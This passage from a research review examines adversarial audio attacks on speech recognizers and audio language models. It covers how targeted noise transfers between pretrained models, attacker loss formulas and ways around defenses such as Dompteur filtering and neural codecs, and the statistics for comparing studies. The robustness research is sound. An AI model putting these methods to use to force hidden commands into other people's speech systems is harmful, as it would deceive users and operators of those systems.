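| Data2Vec Base (selected the noise) | 960 / 960 | 51.7% | 63.4% | 24% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 960 / 960 | 43.6% | 55.7% | 21% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 960 / 100 | 41.8% | 53.9% | 21% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 960 / 960 | 41.4% | 50.7% | 16% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | 960 / 100 | 39.5% | 50.4% | 18% |

Success rose by 8 to 17 percentage points, even though the attack did not account for the language model. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj explain that the targets were correct English sentences, so the language model could repair small mistakes in the transcription. The last column supports this explanation, since the language model corrected 39% to 47% of the errors on the three models where the attack had come closest to the target, and at most 24% on the others.

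They conclude that language models are "more of a liability than a defense". This holds for fluent targets, the only kind they tested. An English language model would probably make it harder to force a system to output mock Latin, which Das and Chau used as a target.

### White-box tests with a language model

The tests on the two proxies were nearly white-box, since the attacker had almost the same models. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj retrained the last layer of each model before computing the noise, but tested it on the public versions. They also optimized the noise to transfer to other models, which left about a fifth of the target words wrong without the language model. A standard white-box attack often produces the target exactly, so a language model would have no errors to correct.

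Targeted attacks have succeeded against Kaldi, whose word graph includes a language model, so having one does not prevent them. In *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022) attacked English and German versions of DeepSpeech, which they describe as using n-gram models. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, followed by the masking method from the attack on Lingvo. Every attack succeeded when the target was about as long as the original, half as long, or the original with a negation added. With targets 50% longer, the success rate was 95% to 97.5%. But they don't say whether the n-gram models were active when they checked the transcripts, and they did not repeat the attacks without the models.

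The German version was easier to attack with the Carlini-Wagner method than the English one, but this comparison cannot show whether a weaker language model was the reason. The German n-gram model was built from 8 million sentences, compared with 220 million for English, and the German recognizer also had much less training audio and almost twice the word error rate.

*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) directly compares DeepSpeech with and without a language model under an untargeted attack. The attack used a network trained to listen to two seconds of speech and predict noise that would disrupt the next half-second. It had white-box access to DeepSpeech, and the noise was limited to 0.8% of the speech's peak amplitude. Adding a language model raised the ordinary word error rate under this attack from 80.2% to 87.6%. Against random noise at 10% of the peak,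 it lowered the rate from 47.1% to 30.7%. A language model can therefore reduce errors caused by random noise without reducing those caused by adversarial noise. With PGD noise computed on the complete recording, the rate was about 100% with or without the language model.

No published experiment appears to run the same targeted white-box attack with and without a language model. An attacker could prepare for one by using the decoder's current best rival r in the loss:

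loss = max(0, A(r) − A(y) + γ · (log Q(r) − log Q(y)) + m)

where m is a small safety margin. The language-model terms only set the lead at which the optimization can stop. The attacker would run the decoder regularly and replace r whenever another sentence came out on top. A fair test of a language model as a defense would report how much louder the noise from such an attack has to be.

### Targeted noise that transfers between pretrained models

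In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from recordings without transcripts, usually by predicting hidden parts of the audio. wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick the correct content for a hidden stretch from several candidates, while HuBERT learns to predict which group of similar sounds the hidden stretch belongs to. Fine-tuning on transcribed speech then turns the network into a recognizer, which has a CTC output in both of these models. Olivier and Raj had already suspected that such pretraining lets adversarial noise transfer between models.

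The recordings from the language-model experiment provided much stronger evidence. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj tested them on 12 models other than the three proxies used to make the noise, with an n-gram model where one was available. The attack success rate was 50% to 81% on six self-supervised models pretrained on the same kind of audiobook recordings as the proxies, and 40% to 64% on the same six without the n-gram models. It was about 20% on two models whose pretraining data was partly or entirely different, and below 8% on the four models without self-supervised pretraining.

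Louder noise widened this gap. At an SNR of 22 dB, success on HuBERT XLarge rose from 81% to 96%, while success on the four models without pretraining fell to between 1% and 4%. The noise still disrupted these four models, with ordinary word error rates of 63% to 91% at 30 dB, but it did not make them output the attacker's words.

This comparison can't rule out the decoder as the cause. All the pretrained models had a CTC output, while three of the four others had attention decoders. The fourth also used CTC, but it was a multilingual recognizer with a word error rate of 21.7% on clean audio.

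### Pretraining with the decoder held fixed

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj therefore compared wav2vec 2.0 models that all had a CTC output but differed in size, pretraining and the amount of transcribed speech. Two had no pretraining. They used a simpler attack, with one proxy at a time and 1,000 steps, and measured success by characters instead of words. They counted only results above 20% as partial successes, because two unrelated sentences score 15% to 20% on this measure. The table includes only proxies fine-tuned on 960 hours and leaves out pairs that shared pretrained weights.

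| Noise computed on | Tested on pretrained models | Tested on models without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 25% to 47% | 7% to 11% |
| Models without pretraining | 2% to 4% | 19% to 23% |

Sharing an output design was not enough for targeted noise to transfer. Whether it transferred depended on pretraining, which suggests that pretraining can matter more than the decoder. But even between separately pretrained wav2vec 2.0 models, the word-level success rate was at most 12%. The much higher figures in the first experiment required the stronger attack with two proxies.

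The models without pretraining were also less accurate, with word error rates of 9.1% and 11.3% on clean speech. To check whether accuracy explained the result, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj included pretrained models fine-tuned on only ten hours or one hour of speech, which had error rates of 11.1% and 24.5%. Noise computed on separately pretrained models still succeeded against them 37% to 43% of the time, so low accuracy does not explain why the models without pretraining resisted transferred noise. It may partly explain why they were poor proxies, since noise computed on the two weak pretrained models also transferred badly to models with different pretraining.

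An earlier result suggests the decoder may matter. The targeted noise that Olivier and Raj computed for a CTC output mostly failed on an attention decoder with the same encoder. However, that attack minimized the noise needed to fool the source model and did nothing to make it transfer. The later attack used a fixed noise limit and left dropout on, which randomly switches off parts of the proxy network at each step. Without dropout, the noise fitted the proxy faster but worked much worse on other models. A decisive test would put a CTC output and an attention decoder on the same pretrained encoder and use the later attack on both.

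In Olivier and Raj's comparison of seven models, direct attacks on wav2vec 2.0 needed somewhat louder noise than attacks on Transformers without pretraining. A pretrained model can therefore be harder to attack in the white-box setting, where the attacker has its weights, while being more vulnerable to attacks transferred from other models.

### Why pretrained models might share weaknesses

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj propose that targeted noise transfers when two models rely on many of the same features of the sound. Speech contains more information than a recognizer needs. People can still understand it with most of its frequencies filtered out, so two recognizers may learn to use different parts of the signal. A network that has to predict hidden parts of the audio must learn many more of its features, which should make separately trained networks more alike.

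A more precise target should require more of this overlap. In a test on image classifiers, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj first used noise to make a classifier predict one chosen class out of ten, and the noise transferred to a second classifier more than 30% of the time. They then tried to make the most probable classes appear in a chosen order. As they specified more classes, transfer fell to about 10%, the level they expected by chance, while success on the original classifier stayed above 95%. This supports the claim about precision, but they did not measure feature overlap between speech models, and they present the role of overlap as a hypothesis.

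### Untargeted transfer in 2026

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, come closer to measuring shared weaknesses, although their attack is untargeted. They change a recording so that several encoders, including HuBERT and Whisper, represent it as differently as possible from the original. They also extract one direction of change shared by the encoders' gradients. On 30 recordings, HuBERT's word error rate was 192% under the full attack, 155% with only the noise along this shared direction, and 26% with only the noise left after removing it. OpenAI trained Whisper on transcribed speech, so this overlap does not seem to require self-supervised pretraining in every model.

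The full attack also transferred to recognizers that Zhang and colleagues had not used to make the noise. At an SNR of about 16 dB, the word error rate on English speech rose from about 2% to 27% for Qwen3-ASR, 64% for VibeVoice and 46% for a commercial OpenAI recognizer. Using a language model as the decoder helped little, as the rate for Qwen2-Audio rose from 3% to 97%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with such decoders can hardly recover the content once the encoder has lost it. Qwen2-Audio may have been an especially easy target because its encoder comes from Whisper.

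Two other untargeted studies have conflicting results on whether noise transfers between CTC models and Whisper. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, noise made for one CTC model disrupted another but barely affected Whisper. Between the CTC models, noise made for HuBERT had about half as much effect on wav2vec 2.0 as noise made for wav2vec 2.0 had on HuBERT.

In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the other direction, from Whisper-small to CTC models. They changed a recording's features in WavLM, another self-supervised network, and used a vocoder to turn the result back into sound. Although they optimized these changes only against Whisper-small, the word error rate reached 39.8% on a HuBERT CTC model and 42.1% on a wav2vec 2.0 CTC model. Ordinary waveform attacks made for Whisper-small mostly transferred poorly. A difference in decoder type therefore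 does not always prevent untargeted attacks from transferring, and the result depends on whether the attacker searches for the perturbation in the waveform or in the features. Some of the errors may come from the vocoder, which can alter speech even without an attack.

Inherited weights can matter even more than similar pretraining. *TransferBreaker* reports that untargeted adversarial noise computed only on public models raised the average word error rate of copies fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic from 16.4% to 92.6%. The noise transferred for both Whisper and self-supervised CTC models. Even after fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish speech, the error rate under attack was about 82%.

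Training the copies on noise made for the public model, along with two other measures, lowered the average to 27.8%. An attacker who applied the same defense to their own model and used it to compute noise could still raise the rate to between 37% and 49% in Polish and Portuguese.

*TransferBreaker* includes no targeted attacks, but the 2022 experiments by Olivier, Abdullah and Raj suggest that shared pretrained weights also help targeted attacks transfer between models. When they computed targeted noise on one fine-tuned version of wav2vec 2.0 Base and tested it on others with the same pretrained weights, word-level success ranged from 18% to 60%.

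## Changing the audio front end

The models in most of these comparisons differ in their audio front ends as well as their decoders. A front end could make attacks harder by giving the attacker poor gradients or by discarding sound that the attacker needs. Poor gradients protect a model only until someone finds a better way to optimize, while discarding sound can raise the minimum noise level that an attack requires. But filters that discard sound often have poor gradients too, so the two effects are easy to confuse in an experiment.

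### Where the gradient breaks down

A feature calculation does not by itself prevent a gradient attack if the attacker can differentiate it. Carlini and Wagner differentiated the MFCC calculation in DeepSpeech, and Schönherr and colleagues differentiated Kaldi's feature calculation. Log-mel features, the usual input of newer models, are MFCCs without the final cosine transform. This transform only computes fixed weighted sums, and if it keeps all of them, a network can undo it in its first layer. There is little reason to expect either type to resist a gradient attack better than the other.

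The logarithm causes more trouble. For a frequency band with energy E, its slope is 1/E, which grows without limit as E approaches zero. *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting* (Wang, Getreuer and colleagues, 2016) describes two common remedies, both using a small constant c. The clipped logarithm, log(max(E, c)), has a slope of zero below c, so the gradient doesn't show that adding enough sound to the band would change the feature. The stabilized logarithm, log(E + c), has a slope of at most 1/c. With either remedy, the gradient is still zero at complete digital silence, because energy is a squared magnitude and the slope of a square is zero at zero.

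Whisper clips its features twice, as Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026) explain in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization*. It raises every energy below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value, then raises anything more than 80 dB below the recording's loudest value to exactly 80 dB below it. A band in a quiet pause may therefore have no gradient of its own. An attacker can avoid this by starting from faint random noise, which lifts most bands above the floor. Pizarro and colleagues made Whisper output all 100 of their target sentences despite the clipping.

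Quantization replaces a value with the nearest entry in a fixed list. A small change usually leaves the chosen entry the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the output jumps at the boundary between two entries. Some newer speech models include this step in a tokenizer that turns audio into discrete codes. Zhang and colleagues avoid the gradient problem by leaving the quantizer out of the optimization and changing the continuous values that enter it. The codes change whenever those values cross a boundary.

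### Attacking a model that reads raw waveforms

wav2vec 2.0 has no fixed feature calculation. Learned layers read the audio samples directly, so the attacker's gradient meets no logarithm or filterbank on the way. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov combined the CTC loss with a penalty on audible noise and optimized the noise over more than 700 simulated rooms at once. A filter that passed 50 to 8,000 Hz stood in for the loudspeaker and the microphone. Random stretches of silence at both ends shifted the timing, because the model cuts the audio into windows and an attacker can't know where they will fall in a new recording.

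The table shows the results of ten playbacks for each version of the attack.

| Version of the attack | Exact transcripts | Target WER | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All simulations, no penalty on audible noise | 0 of 10 | 44% | 1.0 hours |
| All simulations, with penalty | 4 of 10 | 9% | 11.5 hours |
| With penalty, no loudspeaker or microphone filter | 2 of 10 | 20% | 8.2 hours |
| With penalty, no timing shifts | 1 of 10 | 24% | 5.0 hours |
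| With penalty, no room simulation | 0 of 10 | 87% | 1.1 hours |

The penalty may have helped the attack through the extra optimization that came with it, since its weight rose only after the noise had worked in every simulated room. The weight reached 0.15 instead of the planned 1, and listeners could still hear the noise.

The low success rate is due more to the difficulty of playing the sound through the air than to any protection from the waveform input. Olivier and Raj's earlier attacks on wav2vec 2.0 used digital files and produced every target sentence.

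### Changing only the features

In *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, Shah and Raj (2024) came much closer to isolating the front end's effect. They trained the same small Conformer on LibriSpeech with different features, changing little else in the training recipe. Using ten recordings and no language model, they then ran the masking-based attack that Qin and colleagues had developed for Lingvo.

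Some of the features imitate human hearing. Gammatone filters resemble the frequency filters of the inner ear. The frequency-masking features set a component to zero if a louder neighboring sound would make it inaudible. The difference-of-gammatones features subtract a wider copy of each filter from the original, so sound at neighboring frequencies lowers the filter's output.

| Features | Clean WER | SNR of the attack | Target WER |
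|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel | 5.25% | 21.3 dB | 6.62% |
| Gammatone | 4.65% | 15.2 dB | 13.24% |
| Log spectrogram without filterbank | 4.66% | 15.0 dB | 3.68% |
| Power-normalized | 5.69% | 13.4 dB | 8.09% |
| Frequency masking | 5.71% | 10.8 dB | 19.12% |
| Gammatone with frequency masking | 5.02% | 10.1 dB | 7.35% |
| Difference of gammatones | 5.27% | 8.6 dB | 0% |

The attack on the difference-of-gammatones model used noise 12.7 dB louder than the attack on the log-mel model, or about 19 times the energy, although the two models were almost equally accurate on clean speech. On a Branchformer, a larger network, the difference was 11.5 dB. In Olivier and Raj's comparison, adding an attention decoder to a CTC encoder changed the SNR by only 3 to 9 dB. A difference in features could therefore easily hide a difference between decoders or be mistaken for one.

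Discarded information can't fully explain these differences. The plain log spectrogram keeps about five times as many values as the filterbank features, yet the attack on it used noise 6.3 dB louder than on log-mel. The attack itself may also account for part of the differences. Its second stage reduces how audible the noise is, not its total energy, so the SNR doesn't measure the quietest noise that would have worked. The attack is also designed to put noise where louder speech masks it, and several of these features suppress sound there.

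Shah and Raj suspect gradient masking in the frequency-masking features, which had the highest target WER, because setting components to zero makes the calculation discontinuous. The target WERs also probably cover only 136 target words, since all of them are whole multiples of 1/136. On that count, log-mel and gammatone with frequency masking differ by a single word.

Under a second attack, untargeted PGD, the difference-of-gammatones model again lost the least accuracy at every noise level, and the log-mel model again lost the most. Shah and Raj did not attack the MFCC model, which had a clean WER of 8.31%, and did not train a model on raw waveforms. No experiment has compared MFCCs, log-mel features and raw waveforms under the same targeted attack.

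### Dompteur: removing what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer and colleagues built Dompteur, a modified Kaldi system, to take away the parts of the sound where an attacker can hide noise. It uses a hearing model like the one in the original attack on Kaldi, and sets a frequency component to zero if

level ≤ hearing threshold + margin

With a margin of 0 dB, the filter removes only sounds the model predicts are inaudible. A larger margin also removes faint sounds that people can hear. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues then retrained the recognizer from scratch on filtered *Wall Street Journal* recordings.

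The filtering had little effect on accuracy until the margin was increased. The unmodified system had a word error rate of 5.90% on clean speech. The frequency limits alone lowered it to 5.55%. Both filters together raised it to 6.10% with a margin of 0 dB and 7.83% with a margin of 14 dB. Each figure is the best of three training runs.

The attacker knew about both filters and included them in the gradient calculation. The attack used the same 50 recordings, four-word target and four step sizes as the test on unmodified Kaldi. In the table, a recording counts as a success if any step size worked. The SNR is averaged over short segments, as in the earlier test, and then across the successful recordings, using the quietest successful noise for each.

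| System | Successful attacks | Mean SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without a hearing limit | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with a hearing limit | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 3 dB | 50 of 50 | 0.85 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
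| Dompteur, margin 13 dB | 2 of 50 | −13.71 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 0 of 50 | none |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report as their headline result that Dompteur forces the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise. This figure compares the Kaldi attack with a hearing limit to the attack on Dompteur at a margin of 12 dB, where only two attacks worked. The smaller margins give a more reliable comparison because most or all of the recordings contribute to the average. Compared with the Kaldi attack without a hearing limit, the noise was 2.4 dB louder at a margin of 0 dB and 10.5 dB louder at 6 dB.

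The frequency limits contributed little to this. Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked models with only this filter, using 20 recordings and six frequency ranges. The mean SNR stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 dB because the attacker moved the noise into the remaining range. Noticeably fewer attacks succeeded only against the models limited to 3,000 Hz, with 11 and 12 successes out of 20.

The type of recording mattered too. With music in place of speech, the attack noise was 3 dB quieter for Dompteur at a margin of 0 dB than for Kaldi, so Dompteur was easier to attack. At a margin of 12 dB, only three attacks on music worked, but their noise still had less energy than the music.

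### Why the aim is an audible attack

Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try to rule out adversarial inputs. They set no limit on the noise an attacker could add, and an attacker with no limit can replace the recording with somebody speaking the command. A recognizer that rejected this input would also reject ordinary speech. A defense can still ensure that a listener would notice the attack, ideally by hearing the command.

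The same argument applies to the result of 0 out of 50. Dompteur should still transcribe the target if somebody says it clearly, so inputs that work should exist, and the attack must have failed to find them. Replacing the original speech with the target may not need especially loud noise. If both have the same energy, the difference between them, which is the perturbation, has about twice that energy, so the ordinary SNR is about −3 dB. The segmental SNR would be lower because it gives more weight to pauses, but noise at −15.62 dB may still be much louder than necessary.

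The attack may struggle partly because it multiplies the gradient by the same mask of zeros and ones that the filter applies to the sound. A component just below the threshold therefore has no gradient, even though a slight increase would bring it back into the recognizer's input. The gradient also leaves out how a louder sound would raise the thresholds around it. Larger steps helped the attack, raising the number of successes at a margin of 6 dB from 10 with the smallest step size to 43 with the largest. An attacker could also replace the hard mask with a smooth one during optimization, which Eisenhofer and colleagues did not test. They say that the attack had converged after 2,000 steps, but that new attack strategies or other recordings might succeed.

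Eisenhofer and colleagues tested how audible the noise was by having 355 listeners rate the sound quality of originals, deliberately degraded versions, and attacks on Kaldi and Dompteur. They concluded that attacks on Dompteur were easy to tell apart from clean audio and from attacks on Kaldi. They used the cleanest of the recordings that worked at a margin of 12 dB, which if anything made the noise harder to notice. However, their main statistical test covers all six versions together, including the original and the degraded one, so it doesn't isolate the difference between Dompteur and Kaldi.

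### Neural codecs in front of a recognizer

A neural audio codec encodes sound as vectors with one network and rebuilds the sound with another. In between, it replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, approximates the remaining error with a second codebook, and so on. A codec that uses few codebooks loses fine detail, which might include adversarial noise.

In *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) placed the codecs EnCodec, DAC and Mimi in front of the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, without retraining the codecs or the recognizers. They ran only untargeted attacks, each for 100 steps, on LibriSpeech recordings.

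The simplest attacker ignored the codec and ran PGD on the recognizer alone. A second attacker optimized through the codec but treated it in the backward pass as if it left the audio unchanged, which Carlini and Wagner had also done for MP3. This attacker also averaged the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the recording. The table gives the ordinary word error rate with a noise limit of 0.01.

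| Codec | Whisper: codec ignored | Whisper: approximate gradient | wav2vec 2.0: codec ignored | wav2vec 2.0: approximate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.06% | not applicable | 23.23% | not applicable |
| EnCodec | 38.96% | 11.15% | 11.68% | 10.01% |
| DAC | 26.91% | 8.70% | 10.84% | 7.76% |
| Mimi | 32.06% | 10.77% | 10.21% | 7.81% |

The attacker who knew about the codec did less damage than the one who ignored it. This is a clear sign that the first attack was poorly designed, because an attacker who knows about the codec can always use the same noise as one who ignores it. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, Prescott and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the codecs' protection persisted under adaptive attacks.

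They changed this conclusion in a revised version, where they found that the second attack had made little progress in its optimization. They also added a third attack, which replaces the codec's discrete choice of entries with a smooth approximation. This attack made much more progress and generally caused the highest error rates, especially with a small or moderate number of codebooks.

When the attacker ignored the codec, four to eight codebooks usually gave the lowest error rate, because fewer damaged the speech and more let the noise through. Under the stronger third attack, this range mostly lost its advantage, and adding codebooks often lowered the error rate or left it about the same.

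None of these attacks tried to force a particular sentence. Sadasivan and colleagues did test EnCodec against their targeted attack on Qwen2-Audio, and it blocked the attack almost every time. But they hadn't designed the attack to account for the codec, and they warn that an adaptive attack could get past it. Noise reduction was less reliable. It stopped every attack recorded through the air, but 70% of those in the original digital files still worked.

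A filter can also rebuild the sound from its mel spectrogram, as Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) did in *WaveGuard*. The rebuilt audio differs enough from the original to change even the recognizer's own mel features. *WaveGuard* reports that the filter was hard to bypass without clearly audible noise, even though the attacker had a differentiable version of it.

### Trained features and removable filters

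Shah and Raj, and Eisenhofer and colleagues, trained their networks on the changed input, so their experiments concern the recognizer itself. The codecs and the mel reconstruction are removable filters, like the vocoder that Żelasko and colleagues tested. A defender could place any of them in front of a CTC model, an attention model, a transducer or a hybrid system, so a successful defense of this kind is not evidence that the recognizer behind it is robust.

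Dompteur is also partly a filter, because it still removes inaudible sound when in use. But retraining clearly changed the network. Unmodified Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when it received speech without the inaudible parts, so it had been relying on them. With its hearing filter switched off, Dompteur's rate rose only from 6.10% to 6.33%. Eisenhofer and colleagues take this as evidence that the retrained network ignores inaudible sound. Ordinary speech is a weak test of this, however, because an attacker would search for any remaining sensitivity. An attack on Dompteur with the hearing filter off would show how much of the protection comes from the network, but they report none.

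## How far results from different studies can be compared

The published results for DeepSpeech, Lingvo, Kaldi, Whisper and the later multi-model tests cannot be combined into one ranking. Researchers measured noise in different units, often tested 100 recordings or fewer, and gave their attacks different targets and amounts of computation. Some of these differences can be resolved by converting units, but others would require new experiments.

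### Converting between noise measures

Relative peak level and SNR are linked by how far each sound's peak lies above its average (root mean square, or RMS) level. With everything in decibels,

SNR = −(relative peak level) − (speech peak above speech average) + (noise peak above noise average)

A recording that peaks at 0.5 of full scale is about typical of LibriSpeech's test-clean recordings, judging by the levels Lu and colleagues report. If its average level is 15 dB below its peak and every noise sample is +0.01 or −0.01, the relative peak level is 20 · log₁₀(0.01/0.5) = −34 dB and the SNR is 34 − 15 = 19 dB. If the noise instead reaches 0.01 only at its loudest moments and its average level is 12 dB below that peak, the relative peak level is still −34 dB, but the SNR is 31 dB.

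The table converts several published values for this example recording. The last column assumes that the noise is as loud as the limit or level allows throughout the recording.

| Published limit or level | Relative peak level | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Loudest sample 0.01 (Żelasko and colleagues, DeepSpeech 2) | −34 dB | 19 dB |
| Loudest sample 0.75 (the same attack's starting limit for the Transformer) | +3.5 dB | −18.5 dB |
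| Root of summed squares 2.0, five-second recording (Das and Chau) | −37 dB or higher | 22 dB |
| The same limit, ten-second recording | −40 dB or higher | 25 dB |
| SNR of at least 27 dB (*TransferBreaker*) | −42 dB | 27 dB |
| Mean relative peak level of −31 dB (Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech) | −31 dB | 16 dB |

The DeepSpeech noise could have had an SNR of 16 dB or, if it peaked 12 dB above its average, 28 dB. Olivier and Raj needed noise with an SNR of 23 dB for their LSTM CTC model, so we can't tell which noise was louder.

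A fixed limit also allows more noise relative to the speech in some recordings than in others. If a speaker is 6 dB quieter, a limit of 0.01 allows noise that is 6 dB louder relative to the speech. Das and Chau's limit applies to the noise's total energy, so each doubling of a recording's length lowers the average noise level it allows by 3 dB. *TransferBreaker* avoids both problems by calculating a separate limit for each recording. It divides the speech's average level by 10^(27/20), or about 22, which keeps the SNR at or above 27 dB.

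### What 100 recordings can show

A success rate measured on 100 recordings is only an estimate of the rate on all similar recordings. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), shrinks to nothing when every attack succeeds. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 test items. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

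(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Among Olivier and Raj's seven models, a success rate of 66% has a confidence interval of 56% to 75%, and a rate of 91% has one of 84% to 95%. For the five models with a success rate of 100%, the interval starts at about 96%. The intervals for Whisper are much wider because the test used only 17 recordings. Nine successes give an interval of 31% to 74%, and fourteen give 59% to 94%, so the difference between the small and large multilingual models could easily be due to chance.

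The 25-point difference between Olivier and Raj's two LSTM models is too large to be chance. Only nine attacks failed on the CTC model, so if both models faced the same 100 recordings, at most nine attacks succeeded only on the attention model. If all nine did, 34 succeeded only on the CTC model. A split at least as uneven as 34 to 9 would still happen less than once in a thousand tests if the models were equally vulnerable.

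Carlini and Wagner ran 1,000 attacks on only 100 clips, with ten targets for each clip. Results for the same clip tend to be similar, so these attacks provide less information than attacks on 1,000 separate clips would. If the correlation within a clip were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 182 independent attacks. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that accurate intervals for grouped data require both this kind of correction and an adjustment for the number of groups. The same problem affects target WER, because words in the same sentence tend to fail together.

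Average noise levels are uncertain too. The 95% range for DeepSpeech, −15 to −45 dB, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.7 dB if the values are roughly normally distributed. With that spread, the mean of 100 independent recordings has a margin of error of 1.5 dB, and the difference between two such means has a margin of error of 2.1 dB. The 3 dB difference between the attention and CTC outputs of Olivier and Raj's Transformer would then be only slightly larger than the margin of error.

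These margins account for which recordings were tested, but not for random differences between training runs. Lu and colleagues tested their CTC model on 2,620 recordings, so a success rate of 0% means the true rate is below about 0.15%, but only for the one CTC model they trained.

### Attack effort and settings

The same attack settings can produce attacks of different strength on different models. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes a weighted sum of the loss on the target sentence and the noise energy. If one program sums the loss over a 20-token target and another averages it, the target counts one-twentieth as much in the second program at the same weight. The losses for CTC, attention, transducer and hybrid models also have different scales, so an attacker has to choose the weight and step size separately for each model.

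The loss an attack uses can matter as much as its settings. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-examined published defenses for image classifiers. Against one defense, an automated version of PGD left the classifier with 3% accuracy when it used cross-entropy loss and 68% when it used another common loss. Against another, the original test used only 10 PGD steps and left accuracy at 48%. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero. Żelasko and colleagues used seven steps in their PGD attacks.

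Comparing models after an equal number of attack steps can also be unfair, because each step takes longer on a large model than on a small one. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) compares models that remove noise from speech, giving the attack on each model about the same computing time in the main experiments and 5,000 steps in a second test. The most robust model kept its advantage in the second test, so the way computation was divided did not explain that advantage.

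Software faults can also distort results. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last noise it had tried, even if earlier noise had fooled the model and the last had not. Das and Chau used one of these libraries, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Unless the fault had been fixed in the version they used, some of their target WERs may be too high.

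### Checks for gradient masking

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes tests that can reveal whether a model resists an attack or the attack is working badly. The table lists five, with results from speech recognition that should raise suspicion.

| Test | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compare many small steps with one large step | One step does more damage | Transformer trained with label smoothing |
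| Double the number of steps | The attack keeps improving | Das and Chau's models, still improving at 2,000 steps |
| Remove the noise limit | Some attacks still fail | Dompteur with a margin of 14 dB, where none of 50 attacks worked |
| Change the step size or starting point | The result changes greatly | Kaldi with a hearing limit, where 16 to 28 of 50 attacks worked |
| Try noise made without the model's full gradients | It works better than the white-box attack | Neural codecs, where ignoring the codec did more damage |

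An attacker with no noise limit can always substitute clear speech of the target phrase, so a failure in the third test suggests a weakness in the attack. Olivier and Raj's attack came close to the conditions of this test because it started with a large limit. The attack never tightened that limit for the 34 recordings on which it failed against the LSTM attention model, so those failures probably had more to do with the attack's search than with the model's resistance.

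Attacks that don't use gradients are a less useful check when the target is a full sentence, because they are rarely strong enough to make a recognizer output it. Olivier and Raj had to make their genetic attack untargeted to have any success. Noise computed on a similar model is also a weak check, because targeted noise transfers poorly between most recognizers.

Passing such tests doesn't prove that a model is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers had begun to treat five common signs of gradient masking as a complete test. They give a counterexample in which the test does not rule out gradient masking as the main source of the apparent robustness.

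When two attacks rank models differently, Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the models using the most successful attack on each input. This would settle a disagreement between two targeted attacks, but not one between a targeted and an untargeted attack, such as the one in Olivier and Raj's comparison.

### Targets, output units and scores

Longer targets usually need louder noise. At DeepSpeech's rate of about 0.1 dB per extra character, a 16-word sentence of about 85 characters would need noise 5 to 6 dB louder than "OK Google, browse to evil.com" would. That gap is larger than the 3 dB difference between the two outputs of Olivier and Raj's Transformer.

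The wording of the target phrase also matters. In Lu and colleagues' attack on the attention model, the prepended sound had a relative peak level of −23.5 dB when the target was "thank you" and −11.3 dB when it was the misspelled "carpe diem", although the phrases are about equally long. The attack did not search for the quietest possible sound, so the 12 dB difference is only a rough guide to the effect of wording. Unusual targets, such as Das and Chau's mock Latin, may also affect some designs more than others.

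Models also differ in their output units. Some of Olivier and Raj's models output characters from a set of 31, and others output word pieces from a set of 5,000. Suppose a target sentence is 40 characters or 10 word pieces long, and an attack gets each unit right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The attack then produces the exact sentence 67% of the time with characters and 90% of the time with word pieces. However, a wrong character may only misspell a word, while a wrong word piece can replace most of it.

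Success rate and target WER can't be converted into each other. Żelasko and colleagues report a target WER of 4.0% for their Transformer, which would mean 40 wrong words in 100 targets of ten words each. The success rate would be 96% if those errors made up four completely wrong sentences, but 60% if there were one in each of forty sentences.

Reporting both the failure rate and the target word error rate (WER) shows how often attacks fail and roughly how badly. In Olivier and Raj's results, attacks failed more often on the attention LSTM than on the CTC LSTM. Dividing the target WERs by the failure rates suggests that the failures were about equally severe, with about half the target words wrong on both models.

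### One architecture in two languages

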